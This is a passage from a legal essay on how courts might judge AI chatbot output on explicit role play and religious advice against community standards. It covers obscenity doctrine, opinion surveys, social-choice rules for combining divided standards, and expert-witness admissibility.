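| All 94 always agree | 5% | 4.7 |
| Five always condemn it and 89 never do | 100% | 5 |

Correlation makes it less likely that any district will condemn a scene, but if one does, more of the others are likely to condemn it too. A few reliably strict districts, as in the last row, have the opposite effect, because the scene is certain to fail there even though the average risk is still about 5 percent. The strictest districts therefore matter more than the average one. The company could identify them if it could find out what their residents think.

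The danger also depends on who chooses the district. A prosecutor can look for a strict one, and the Tampa post office box might have made Little's lawyers suspect that this had happened. Private plaintiffs have less choice, since they can usually sue only where they live, where the events happened or where the company is based. But a company that gives the same chatbot to users in every district will eventually have to defend it in a strict one.

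### All adults online, or the chatbot's own users

Little's lawyers also suggested an internet standard. Adults online might have been a distinct group in 1998, but nearly all American adults now use the internet, so their standard is in effect the national one. If the group included foreigners, an American defendant's rights would depend partly on opinion in other countries. And if jurors judged by what they saw online, they would mostly see the views of the people who post the most.

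The users of a particular chatbot are in one respect a more natural community, because they encounter its output and have more at stake than people who have never opened the app. The company could also show what its users ask for, which is better evidence than a juror's guess about the nation's standards.

A standard based on an app's own users would be skewed because users select themselves. People who dislike an explicit app leave, and those who remain will tolerate nearly anything it offers. A company could loosen the standard it has to meet by driving away its more easily offended customers. The standard would also fail to protect the man who regrets his role play, since he would be outnumbered by people who enjoy the product. In defamation law, a respectable minority's opinion can be enough to make a statement defamatory. But obscenity law uses the average adult, and a users' standard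 would count sensitive adults in that average only if they subscribed.

### When the company can tell where the user is

Kennedy and O'Connor relied on a trial judge's 1999 finding that a website generally couldn't keep its content out of any particular place. That is much less true now, because a company can usually infer a user's state from the internet connection or billing address. In 2024 Pornhub blocked visitors from Texas because of the state's age-check law. Users can hide their location with software, and their county is harder to identify than their state. But a chatbot company has far more control over where its content goes than Kilbride had over his spam.

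A chatbot composes each scene for one person, so it can refuse a request in Mississippi and grant the same request in California without the company maintaining two websites. A judge who follows *Little* would probably apply *Sable* and put the burden of complying with local standards on the company. A judge in the Ninth Circuit would have a harder choice, because *Kilbride* applies to the internet in general but rests on senders' inability to control where their messages go.

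One appeal has already involved sexual material sent to a single reader. Ralph Maldonado sent it online to someone he believed was a young girl, and the judge told the jurors to use the standards of the counties in California's Eastern District where they lived. Maldonado argued that the right community was either the nation or the place that received the messages, not the place he sent them from. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction in an unpublished decision, *United States of America v. Ralph Anthony Maldonado* (2012). It reasoned that his trial had ended two months before *Kilbride*, that nothing in the 2002 opinions limited jurors to the recipient's community, and that the material was obscene by any community's standards. If the sender's community can count, jurors near a chatbot company's headquarters could apply their own standards to a scene that a man read in Mississippi. A devout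 Mississippian who joined the coordinated suits in San Francisco might face such jurors.

Tailoring output by place would respect Burger's wish to let communities differ, but it would hurt users in strict places. No company can look up what the Northern District of Mississippi accepts, so it would guess cautiously and probably turn off explicit scenes for the entire state. A novelist in Jackson or a gay man in a small Delta town would lose scenes that most adults where he lives might have tolerated, and that he could lawfully keep at home if he got them elsewhere.

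His neighbours would gain little, since they would never have seen the scene. Burger's sentence about Maine and Mississippi concerned *public* depiction, and a private chat is hardly public. That argument may fail in court, because Sable's callers also listened alone and the justices still applied local standards. But the national standard seems fairer for private conversations between adults and chatbots. Although it is vague and jurors will lean toward local opinion when they apply it, it gives an adult who disagrees with his neighbours something to appeal to.

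Tailoring by age is easier to defend. People who disagree about explicit role play for adults mostly agree that a 13-year-old shouldn't have it. Companies can check age by asking for identification, and OpenAI has described software that estimates whether a user is under 18.

Tailoring religious advice by place would be much worse. Suppose a company fears negligence verdicts in devout counties and makes its chatbot say less there about reasons to leave a church. The First Amendment would stop a court from ordering this, but it wouldn't stop the company from choosing to do it. A churchgoer there with doubts would then hear from the chatbot roughly what she already hears from her neighbours, and a believer in a secular city might hear less about reasons to stay in a church.

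### The rules that payment companies set

Albert argues that this legal debate is now largely irrelevant because payment companies set the standard for sexual material online. A pornography site can't operate easily without Visa or Mastercard, so it follows their rules and those of the smaller firms that process payments. Sites receive lists of forbidden words and acts, which commonly include scenes with hypnosis or apparent drunkenness, though much of the banned material is lawful. Mastercard's rule borrows language from *Miller*, banning images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", but it doesn't refer to any community.

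The result is close to the national standard that Burger thought impossible, but it covers many nations and no jury applies it. Sellers get no judgment on a particular work and no public reasons. Towns can still add their own restrictions, but they can't remove Mastercard's, however tolerant they are. Albert also calls the enforcement haphazard, so the rules may be the same everywhere but applied unevenly.

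Companies that make AI models have a similar power, which is in one way more direct because they decide in training what a model will write, while a payment company can only threaten a seller. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and OpenAI later postponed the change. Both decisions affected adults in San Francisco and rural Mississippi alike, and neither depended on any community's standards.

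Users have more ways to avoid a developer's restrictions than sellers have to avoid Mastercard's. They can switch to a more permissive chatbot, or run an open model on a laptop, as Anderegg did. But a company that charges for an explicit chatbot has to satisfy both its payment processor and its model supplier, and either can refuse material that no jury would condemn.

Albert suggests that payment rules may change the law, because people's idea of healthy sexual interest depends partly on what they have been able to see. Chatbot usage policies could have the same effect. If every major chatbot refuses to write explicit scenes for ten years, jurors may come to regard such scenes as abnormal, and a prosecutor could cite the refusals as evidence that the community doesn't accept them. If most chatbots write them, the defence could argue that the community does. Either way, jurors would learn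 the community's standard partly from the choices of a few companies, possibly including the defendant.

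## Measuring what a community accepts and combining divided answers

Once a judge has chosen the community, the court has to find out what its members accept. In obscenity cases, the Supreme Court leaves this to the jurors' own knowledge, and a prosecutor can win without any evidence of local opinion. Researchers have tested how well people know their neighbours' standards, and defendants have offered surveys to replace jurors' guesses. But even a perfect survey would show that people disagree, and the court would still need a way to combine their answers into one standard.

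### What people know about their neighbours

In 1990 Joseph Scott, an academic who also testified in obscenity trials, and his colleagues compared people's own standards for sexual material with what they took their community's standards to be. People's own standards were the best predictor of what they believed about the community's. Under *Hamling*, a juror is supposed to set her own opinion aside and judge by her neighbours' views, but she may have little besides that opinion to go on.

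If jurors mostly report their own views, a jury is a poll of twelve people. In a county split evenly over explicit role play, about one randomly chosen jury in seven would have at least nine members on the same side.

In a later experiment, reported in *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), Linz, Donnerstein and colleagues randomly assigned a representative sample of residents of western Tennessee to watch sexually explicit films at issue in an obscenity case, violent films, or control material. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from what they watched rather than who they were. Linz had published a similar study from Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1991, which his team had prepared for a defendant facing obscenity charges there.

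The Tennessee residents said the sex films didn't appeal to a shameful or morbid interest in sex and weren't patently offensive. If a jury had agreed, the films would have been lawful. The residents said they would be much less accepting if the films showed rape or bondage, and they accepted almost nothing with actors under 18. Linz and colleagues found no evidence that a majority accepted the violent "slasher" films, which obscenity law doesn't cover. But the participants believed most other people in the community tolerated those films.

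People can therefore be wrong about their community even when they have just watched the material. This is consistent with Scott's finding, because a person's own standard can predict whether her estimate is higher or lower than other people's even if nearly everyone's estimate is too high.

The answers about prurient interest are probably the least reliable, because few people will tell a researcher that a film appealed to something shameful in them. People who agree to watch hard-core films for a study may also be harder to offend than those who refuse.

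The wording of the question also matters. Courts have used both "accept" and "tolerate" to describe the community's attitude, and the U.S. Supreme Court hasn't clearly chosen between them. Linz and colleagues quote advice to prosecutors to insist on "accept", because it sets a higher bar for the defendant. A Texas appeals court consulted a dictionary and found the two words nearly interchangeable. Survey respondents may distinguish them, since a devout woman can tolerate her neighbour's explicit chatbot without accepting it.

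A critic named Proctor raised a more basic objection, that surveys of this kind lack a measuring scale. 30 degrees means the same thing on every thermometer, but two residents who both call a scene "very offensive" may mean different things, and nobody has established how far "very" is from "patently". A researcher can count how many people say that a scene goes too far, but each of them has judged it by their own standard.

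### What judges demand of a survey

Surveys got their most favourable reception from an Illinois appeals court in *People v. Nelson* (1980). The defence had interviewed 770 adults across the state, and a majority found depictions of sex and nudity acceptable. The court called this strong evidence that the community would tolerate explicit films as long as only adults could see them. It added that a survey may be the only way to prove how acceptable something is, rather than how available, and that without one jurors might well apply their personal standards.

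Few other courts have been as open to surveys. Levine and Chao (2026), in *The Empirical Double Standard*, found fewer than 30 published opinions since *Miller v. California* that discuss surveys of community standards in obscenity cases, and most of them went against the survey. In *Commonwealth v. Trainor* (1978), the highest court of Massachusetts accepted surveys in principle but rejected a telephone poll of 200 adults in the Boston area. The judges doubted that the Boston area represented the whole state. They also objected that the questions were mainly about whether willing adults should be able to get explicit material, not whether the material was obscene.

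In *United States v. Pryba* (1990), a federal appeals court thought that asking people by telephone whether nudity offends them was "a far cry" from showing them the material. Wisconsin's supreme court later agreed that survey questions can't convey how explicit a film is. In a survey offered in a Georgia prosecution of the publisher Larry Flynt, 76 of 100 people said that standards on nudity and sex had become more accepting. The court excluded the survey because it didn't ask about the eleven magazines in the case. One of the judges also feared that obscenity trials would fill up with conflicting sex surveys.

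Each of these objections has some merit, but meeting all of them is very hard. A defendant would need a statewide sample of people who had seen the actual material and answered questions about both prurient interest and patent offensiveness. That is close to the Tennessee experiment and far more work than a telephone poll. It also suits a film better than a chatbot conversation, because the man who regrets his explicit role play, or the company he is suing, would have to show several hundred strangers a transcript in which he discusses his divorce.

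Judges also disagree with survey researchers, who tend to ask people for their own opinions. In *Saliba v. State* (1985), an Indiana appeals court set out seven requirements for a poll, most of them about sound sampling, wording and analysis. It also held that a poll must ask what the community accepts, not what respondents personally accept. In Tennessee, the choice between these two questions would have decided the result for the slasher films, which lacked majority acceptance when people gave their own views but seemed tolerated when people guessed at the views of others.

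The question in the Indiana poll avoids the difficulty, although the court didn't present it that way. The poll asked whether respondents personally thought it acceptable for the average adult to see any sexual depiction that he or she wanted to. As in the Canadian tolerance test, respondents gave their own views of what *other* people may see. They didn't have to guess what their neighbours thought, and the court could count the answers itself.

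Other judges have objected to who was surveyed. A federal judge in North Carolina dismissed a poll of an adult shop's customers, comparing it to asking "the fox to guard the hen house". He would presumably also object to a chatbot company's survey of its own subscribers.

### Why civil courts are more willing

Courts admit surveys much more readily in commercial lawsuits than in obscenity cases. Levine and Chao compared three areas of civil law (trademarks and false advertising, patents, and antitrust) with three of criminal law (obscenity, the death penalty, and police searches). In all six, the legal test depends partly on what ordinary people think. Civil judges regularly admit surveys they consider flawed and let the jury decide how much weight to give them, while judges in obscenity cases treat similar flaws as reasons to exclude a survey.

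Survey evidence has had less success in the other two criminal areas, the death penalty and privacy. The U.S. Supreme Court has relied on polls in a death penalty case only once, in *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), when it banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. In a footnote, it cited more than 20 polls and surveys, in which between 56 and 83 percent of respondents opposed such executions. Rehnquist, who wrote *Hamling*, argued in dissent that only legislation and jury verdicts could show the nation's standards. The Court has never relied on a survey to decide what privacy society considers reasonable.

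Judges listen to shoppers about whether they confuse two brands, but seek no outside help on pornography, punishment and policing. Levine and Chao considered explanations such as different rules of evidence or higher stakes, and found none that fits. They conclude that judges feel no need for help on those three subjects because they have strong moral intuitions about them. Few judges have moral intuitions about brand confusion.

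The evidence supports the pattern better than the explanation. Levine and Chao read published opinions, which in obscenity cases come almost entirely from appeals by convicted defendants. If a defendant's survey persuaded the jury to acquit, there would be no appeal to read. Levine and Chao also acknowledge that the six areas aren't perfectly comparable. Nobody has observed the judges' intuitions directly, and civil judges may be more familiar with surveys.

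A suit over a chatbot's explicit role play or religious advice would help to test the theory, because it would be a civil case about a moral question. If judges' treatment of surveys depends on the civil setting, the judge can be expected to admit a sound survey, but if it depends on moral intuition, she can be expected to be as suspicious as the judges in *Trainor* and *Pryba*. The ruling would matter most to whichever party belongs to the local moral minority, since jurors without a survey are likely to assume that their neighbours agree with them.

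### What 400 answers can prove

Suppose a judge admits a survey of a county's adults. Of the 400 who answered, 224, or 56 percent, said that a company may sell explicit role play to an adult who asks for it. The usual margin of error allows for the luck of the draw. With a random sample of this size, it is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049

so the company's expert would report a range of about 51 to 61 percent, which is entirely above half.

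But suppose the researchers had tried to reach 1,000 people and 600 never answered. The margin of error is valid only if those 600 resemble the 400 who did. If all 600 would have said no, only 224 of the 1,000 approve, or about 22 percent, and if all 600 would have said yes, 824 approve, or about 82 percent. Without an assumption about the 600, the survey shows only that between 22 and 82 percent of the 1,000 approve, even before allowing for sampling error.

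Neither extreme is plausible, and pollsters reduce the problem by weighting answers so that the sample matches the county's age, sex and education. But a much smaller difference would eliminate the majority. It would disappear if 46 percent of the people who didn't answer approve, instead of 56 percent. They might differ on this subject because some may hang up out of disgust at the topic, and others because they use such chatbots and would rather not discuss it.

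Courts require respondents to see the actual material, which makes this worse because more people will refuse to read a pornographic transcript than to answer a question about one. A court therefore has to choose between a precise question and a high response rate. The best compromise may be to run two surveys, one that shows the transcript and one that only describes it, and to be confident in the result only if they agree.

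A survey can also only count answers. Jurors must still decide whether a result of 56 percent is enough for the community to "accept" something, because *Miller v. California* gives no figure.

### Simulated reasonable people

Language models may offer a cheaper way to estimate opinion. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether they can stand in for people judging what is reasonable. He asked each model to answer as an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic Protestant who leans Democratic. Each answer came from a new session with no memory of the others, so he could randomly assign versions of a story to sessions, as researchers do with human participants. He repeated three published studies this way, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

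The first was Jaeger's research on carelessness, in which participants judged someone who skipped a precaution about 5 points more harshly on a 21-point scale if 90 percent of people took it than if 10 percent did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of about 1 point, which could have been chance. How common the precaution was also affected the models' judgments more than whether it was worth its cost, but both effects were larger than in Jaeger's participants, at 9.7 and 4.4 points. The models may have given cost more weight because they had learned from legal texts that it should matter.

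In the second study, a shopper buys something only for the reward points, and a sales clerk lies to him either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People had thought the lie about the points mattered more to him, yet they also thought he had consented more fully in that case. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this odd pattern. But they rated his consent far lower than people had, and the gap in consent ratings between the two lies was only about a third as large.

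The third study was about a hidden fee in a contract. Like ordinary people, all eight models answered that a court would probably enforce the fee, that the customer had consented to it less clearly, and that it was unfair. Five of the eight answered more like ordinary people than like legally trained respondents, which could easily happen by chance. On average, the models rated the fee as less fair than ordinary people did.

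Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters. That seems right. He also acknowledges that information about the original studies may have leaked into the results. Separate sessions don't share information with each other, but each could draw on the same published article if it was in the model's training data.

These results give little support for using models on disputed values. None of the three studies concerned a question that divides people by religion or politics, and all three compared averages. An average would not show that half a county approves of something and half condemns it. Arbel warns that models lean toward majority opinion, may stereotype minorities, and go out of date as attitudes change. He also suspects that safety training lowered the models' ratings of consent, and the same training could easily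 distort their answers about explicit role play.

Chatbot suits also raise a conflict of interest. One of the eight models came from OpenAI, and a judge could hardly accept a defendant's own model as evidence of how much its output offends people. Arbel recommends that courts disclose which model they used and how they prompted it, let both sides test alternatives, compare the answers with real surveys, and consult the minorities affected. With those safeguards, a model could help a party with little money find a confusing survey question before paying for real interviews, but it shouldn't supply the percentage that goes to the jury.

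### Why a community may have no standard to find

Alan Miller, the legal economist behind the "union rule" for negligence, argues in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024) that a court couldn't work out a community standard in any way that judges would accept, even if it knew every adult's opinion of every possible work.

He treats a standard as a complete list of which books, films and pictures are obscene, and assumes that nobody's list bans everything. He then asks for a rule that combines everyone's lists into a single community list, which also can't ban everything. The rule should meet four conditions, or axioms.

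- Homogeneity: if everybody has exactly the same list, the community's list is that list.
- Responsiveness: if some people become more tolerant and nobody becomes less so, the community can't become stricter.
- Anonymity: each person's opinion counts equally, whoever that person is.
- Neutrality: the rule favours no work over another, so any difference in how it treats two novels has to come from people's opinions of them.

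Majority rule seems to meet all four, but it can fail. Suppose Ann permits only the first of three stories, Ben only the second and Carla only the third. Two of the three people condemn each story, so majority rule bans all three.

A court could try to repair this by allowing any story with at least one defender whenever the majority would ban them all. All three stories would then be lawful. Suppose Ann comes to tolerate the second story as well. That story now has a majority, so the repair no longer applies and the first and third stories become obscene. Ann's greater tolerance of the second story could therefore lead to someone going to prison for selling the third, which violates responsiveness.

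Miller proves that only one rule meets all four conditions, and it bans a work only if everyone considers it obscene. The original example with Ann, Ben and Carla illustrates the main idea. Each story has exactly one defender, so a rule that treats people equally and stories equally must treat all three stories alike. It can't ban them all, so it must permit them all, which means one defender is enough. If more people come to tolerate a story, responsiveness keeps it lawful. A work with no defender must be obscene, by a similar argument from homogeneity.

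No prosecutor could win under that rule, because the defendant would only have to say that he liked the book. Miller concludes that the community standards courts describe "do not, and cannot, exist". The law can adopt unanimity, give up one of the four conditions, or stop relying on community members' opinions, as Canada did when it moved to a harm test.

The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the community can't ban everything. *Miller v. California* already protects any work that has serious value or doesn't show the listed sexual acts. If the community votes only on the remaining works, and it is acceptable for all of them to be judged obscene, majority rule satisfies all four conditions. Alan Miller anticipates this objection and answers that people's standards cover all works, and that "obscene" means much worse than average, which can't be true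 of every work. Someone who thinks all hard-core pornography is obscene could reasonably remain unconvinced, because she is comparing it with everything else that people write and film.

His argument is more damaging to judges who speak of an "average" standard. An average requires a single scale from the least to the most offensive work, and he says no court or commentator has found an objective one. Proctor makes a similar complaint about surveys. Miller's result is less troubling for negligence law, where courts use the community's standard as a means to some other goal, such as fewer accidents, so a useful fiction may be good enough. In obscenity law, the offence to the community is the main reason for the punishment, so it matters more whether the community has a standard at all.

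### Setting the lower and upper limits separately

If conduct lies on one scale, there are much better rules. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, considers cases in which each person accepts a continuous range, such as driving speeds that are neither too slow nor too fast. He proposes "endpoint rules", which combine everyone's lower limits and everyone's upper limits separately.

His simplest example has three people, who accept the ranges (1,6), (2,3) and (4,5). Two of them accept any point between 2 and 3 or between 4 and 5, but only the first accepts the points from 3 to 4. A majority vote on each point would therefore have the strange result that the community approves of 2.5 and 4.5 but condemns 3.5. By the same logic, in a defamation case it could be an insult to call someone a moderate but not to call him a liberal or a conservative.

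The median rule, one of the endpoint rules, avoids the gap. The lower limits, in order, are 1, 2 and 4, so the middle one is 2. The upper limits are 3, 5 and 6, so the middle one is 5. The community's range is (2,5).

That range includes 3.5, although two of the three people reject it. Miller defends this result because they reject it for opposite reasons, one thinking it too high and the other too low. Under the rule, a point is in the range if enough people accept something lower and enough people accept something higher. 3.5 qualifies because two of the three accept something lower and two accept something higher. This makes sense for speed limits and political labels, but it means that a defendant can win even if most of the community would condemn exactly what he did.

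A court or legislature can make the rule stricter or looser by choosing which limits to use. With the same three people, the choices include these:

| Lower limit used | Upper limit used | What the community accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest, 1 | The highest, 6 | 1 to 6 |
| The second lowest, 2 | The second highest, 5 | 2 to 5 |
| The lowest, 1 | The third highest, 3 | 1 to 3 |
| The third lowest, 4 | The highest, 6 | 4 to 6 |

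The first row is the most tolerant rule, under which one person's approval is enough. The second is the median rule, the strictest that treats both directions alike. The last two rows are lenient in one direction and strict in the other, which might suit driving, where going too fast and going too slowly are dangerous in different ways. A rule can't be very strict in both directions. If it took the third lowest lower limit and the third highest upper limit, the range would have to start at 4 and end at 3. In general, if the rule takes the *p*-th lowest lower limit and the *q*-th highest upper limit among *n* people, *p* + *q* can't exceed *n* + 1.

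Miller proves that the endpoint rules are the only ones that satisfy four conditions. Responsiveness and anonymity mean roughly what they did for obscenity. Continuity means that a tiny change in people's ranges changes the community's range only slightly. Ordinal neutrality means that only the order of the points matters, not the distances between them, so nobody has to measure how much further left one opinion is than another. If the rule must also treat both directions alike, which he calls direction neutrality, *p* and *q* must be equal.

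Ordinal neutrality partly answers Proctor. A survey for an endpoint rule would need only a set of examples that everyone puts in the same order, not a measure of how offensive each one is. Respondents could then mark the first and last examples they accept.

The endpoint rules also discourage exaggeration. Suppose a court averaged the limits instead. The three upper limits average about 4.7, which is too low for the person who accepts (4,5). If she claims 6, the average rises to exactly 5, her true limit. Under the median rule, the same lie moves the upper limit from 5 to 6, which is higher than she wants. Miller calls a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. He shows that endpoint rules are the only strategyproof rules that count everyone equally and shift the community's range by the same amount when everyone's range shifts. He assumes that people always prefer results closer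 to their own range at both ends. Strategyproofness would matter more for paid evaluators or survey respondents who know about the lawsuit than for jurors, who never report a range.

### Whether chatbot outputs fit on one scale

Political slant is the most promising case, and Miller mentions it himself. A developer could ask evaluators how far left or right an answer about taxes may lean, then combine their ranges with an endpoint rule. An American court couldn't punish answers outside the combined range, because the First Amendment protects them, but the company could use the range to adjust its model. Even in this case, a left-right scale doesn't measure accuracy. An accurate answer can still sound partisan, so a company that trained its chatbot to stay inside the range might have to suppress a true statement.

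Explicit role play is harder to place on a single scale. Scenes could be ranked from a kiss to the most graphic, but the Tennessee residents accepted graphic sex and objected to rape and bondage. Others might object to adultery, or to a comic story about a priest and a nun. If one juror would allow a graphic but tender scene and reject a mild but cruel one, and another juror would do the reverse, no single ranking fits both. People may also accept more explicit material if the company checks ages more strictly, which is a trade-off between two scales. Miller gives a similar example, in which faster driving requires more training, and leaves the problem of several scales for future research.

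A court could test the assumption before relying on it by having residents rank ten sample scenes from mildest to most offensive. If their rankings mostly agree, an endpoint rule is worth considering. If they don't, there is no shared scale on which to place the limits.

Religious advice seems to have a natural scale, from 0 for urging a user to leave her church to 10 for urging her to stay. Suppose a county has 100 adults. Secular adults accept answers from 0 to 4, devout adults accept answers from 6 to 10, and nobody accepts the evasive answers in between. The next table compares the median rule, which uses the 50th limit from each end, with a looser rule that uses the 20th.

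| Secular and devout adults | Median rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51 and 49 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 49 and 51 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Under the median rule, the majority's range becomes the law, and two people changing their minds could reverse it, just as they could under a simple majority. The looser rule gives the same result for any split with at least 20 adults on each side. A chatbot may urge the woman to leave or to stay, and neither her claim nor the opposite one succeeds on the advice alone.

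The looser rule also permits the answers between 4 and 6, although nobody in the county accepts them. This follows from the model's assumption that anything between two acceptable answers is also acceptable. That assumption is fair for driving speeds, but it can fail for opinions, because some people would rather hear a frank opinion they disagree with than a vague one.

Setting the cutoff at 20 out of 100 is a moral choice that mathematics can't settle. If a view held by 5 adults in 100 is too rare to protect, and a view held by 40 is common enough, the cutoff belongs somewhere between those figures. A legislature could publish a figure, which would give companies better notice than the phrase "community standards" does. It would also let people argue openly about how large a minority has to be before the majority must tolerate what that minority accepts.

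## Deciding which expert witnesses the jury may hear

The side that offers a survey usually has to call the researcher who ran it, because the other side can't cross-examine a survey. Most witnesses may say only what they saw or heard and give a few everyday opinions, such as that a driver seemed drunk. Experts may give opinions about events they never saw, but the judge first decides whether the jury may hear those opinions. In the suit by the woman who left her church, the judge would apply the same rules to her psychiatrist, an engineer who tests chatbots, and a philosopher who would say that the chatbot had wronged her.

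### The judge's steps under Rule 702

Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert witness to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not true.

1. The witness's specialized knowledge will help the trier of fact to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
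2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The judge would probably let the woman's psychiatrist testify, within limits. Her training qualifies her to diagnose depression but not to explain how a company trains a language model. She can help the jurors because most of them don't know what causes severe depression. She needs enough facts, so the judge might exclude her testimony if she read only the ten worst pages of a five-month transcript. Her method has to include ruling out other likely causes. If her evidence shows only that the conversations contributed to the illness, she may not say that they were its sole cause.

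The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule on December 1, 2023. Daniel Capra, a law professor who has worked for the rules committee since 1996, explains the change in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The requirements had been in the rule since 2000, but many judges let doubtful experts testify and left it to the jurors to notice that the facts were insufficient or the method misapplied. The committee also reworded the fourth requirement so that judges would look at the opinion itself and exclude it if it went further than the method allows. Capra had drafted an outright ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it, and other critics feared endless quarrels over words like "definitely".

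The burden of proof matters a great deal when the subject is morality. A judge who sees an even chance that a philosopher's method is reliable must now exclude the philosopher's testimony, because an even chance isn't "more likely than not".

### Frye, Daubert and Kumho Tire

The older test comes from a murder trial in Washington, D.C. James Frye wanted to call a psychologist who had given him an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the appeals court kept the evidence out because the technique hadn't gained "general acceptance" in its field.

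In the 1980s, two children with serious birth defects sued Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused such defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of the published figures. The lower courts excluded this testimony because scientists didn't generally accept the experts' methods.

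In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye* in federal courts. Justice Harry Blackmun told judges to consider whether the expert's theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method produces errors, and whether the field accepts it. Capra remarks that everyone can find something to quote in *Daubert*. Lawyers who want an expert admitted quote Blackmun's advice that cross-examination is the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, while their opponents quote what he wrote about the judge as gatekeeper. In 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and again excluded the families' experts.

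*Daubert* was about scientific testimony, but many experts aren't scientists. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a family sued over a tire that blew out on their minivan and killed a passenger. Their expert had looked at the tire, felt it, and concluded it was defective. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. It ruled that judges must check every kind of expert for reliability, though they needn't use all of Blackmun's questions each time, and that an expert should be as rigorous in court as a good practitioner is at work. Justice Stephen Breyer added that general acceptance means little if the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

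Several states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still use a version of *Frye*. California, where the coordinated ChatGPT suits are pending, does too, but its courts apply the test mainly to new scientific techniques and usually not to a doctor's opinion. California's supreme court has also told trial judges to exclude speculative expert testimony. Florida's courts switched to *Daubert* in 2019. The two tests probably lead to the same ruling for most witnesses. An ethicist might fail either test, because philosophers have no generally accepted way to settle a moral dispute and no error rate to report.

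### Opinions on the final question, and unfair prejudice

Experts once had to avoid the question the jury would decide. Rule 704 ended that ban, except for opinions on whether a criminal defendant had the mental state the crime requires. But the rule's drafters still expected judges to stop witnesses from telling jurors what result to reach. In their example, a dispute over a will, a witness shouldn't say whether the dead man had the legal capacity to make one, but may say whether he understood what he owned and who his family were.

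An engineer may say that a company never tested how its chatbot behaves over long conversations. He shouldn't say that the company was negligent, because negligence is a legal standard that the judge has to explain. Moral words such as "manipulative" are harder to handle, because jurors may hear condemnation even when a psychologist is only describing a technique.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. The word "substantially" means the rule favors letting evidence in. Useful evidence always hurts one side's case, so prejudice is unfair only if it invites jurors to decide on an improper basis, such as anger or religious loyalty. Blackmun thought this rule gives judges more control over experts than over other witnesses, because expert evidence can be powerful and misleading. A judge might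 therefore admit a sociologist's account of how a church treats people who leave, but exclude a bishop's account of what will happen to their souls.

### Four kinds of testimony in a chatbot case

The table gives examples of what a judge would probably allow and exclude in the churchgoer's suit and in the suit over explicit role play.

| Subject | Witness | Probably allowed | Probably excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
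| Cause and injury | Psychiatrist | "The conversations contributed to her depression." | "Losing her faith was itself an injury." |
| What people believe | Sociologist | "Most adults here would let other adults read such a scene." | "So the company did nothing wrong." |
| Professional custom | AI safety engineer | "Most developers were testing for flattery by then." | "The company was negligent." |
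| What is right | Ethicist or theologian | "Her church teaches that leaving is a grave sin." | "It was wrong to tell her to leave." |

Psychiatrists can diagnose an illness more easily than they can prove what caused it. The woman's psychiatrist must show that long conversations with a chatbot can cause or worsen depression, and then that they did so in her patient. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let a trial judge exclude experts because the gap between their studies and their conclusion about one man's cancer was too large. Research on chatbots and mental illness is recent, so companies will argue that the gap is too large here as well. They will also point to the woman's break with her parents as another possible cause, and she will answer that the chatbot caused the break.

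Psychiatry has some rules for separating moral distress from illness. The standard American manual of mental disorders lists a "religious or spiritual problem", with loss of faith as an example, among conditions that may need a clinician's attention but aren't disorders. The World Health Organization's classification includes compulsive sexual behaviour, but a person doesn't qualify if his distress comes entirely from moral disapproval of what he did. A psychiatrist following that classification couldn't diagnose the man who regrets his role play with compulsive sexual behaviour merely because he thinks he sinned, but she could still diagnose depression if he has the symptoms.

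Whether jurors hear from a social scientist depends heavily on the judge. Joseph Scott, who had compared people's own standards with what they thought their community's were, used much the same method in two obscenity cases in the 1980s. In Catawba County, North Carolina, he visited 38 places that sold adult magazines, 12 video outlets and three adult bookstores, counted subscribers to the cable company's adult channel, and read letters to the local newspapers. He couldn't show the disputed magazines to randomly chosen residents, because doing so would have been a crime if the magazines were obscene. The trial judge wouldn't let him say whether the average adult there would find the magazines patently offensive. An appeals court ordered a new trial because his opinion would have helped the jurors.

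Scott spent eight days in northern Virginia visiting shops and talking to clerks and newspaper editors for the defence in *Pryba*. Sordillo (1990), in *Emasculating the Defense in Obscenity Cases*, describes how Judge T. S. Ellis excluded Scott's testimony, calling the work an "unscientific poll of purveyors and purchasers of smut" and saying it would be ludicrous to treat it as expert testimony. Ellis also excluded the psychologist who had run the defence's opinion survey. Some jurors later told a reporter that, with no expert or survey to guide them, they had judged the material through the eyes of their parents, relatives and neighbours.

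The two rulings are hard to reconcile, and a defendant can't use them to plan a defense. But Ellis had a point about the method. Sales show that some people want a product, but a few hundred customers can keep a shop open even if most of a county's 100,000 residents want it closed. Usage figures for an explicit chatbot have the same weakness. They would show how many local adults pay for it, but not what the rest would tolerate.

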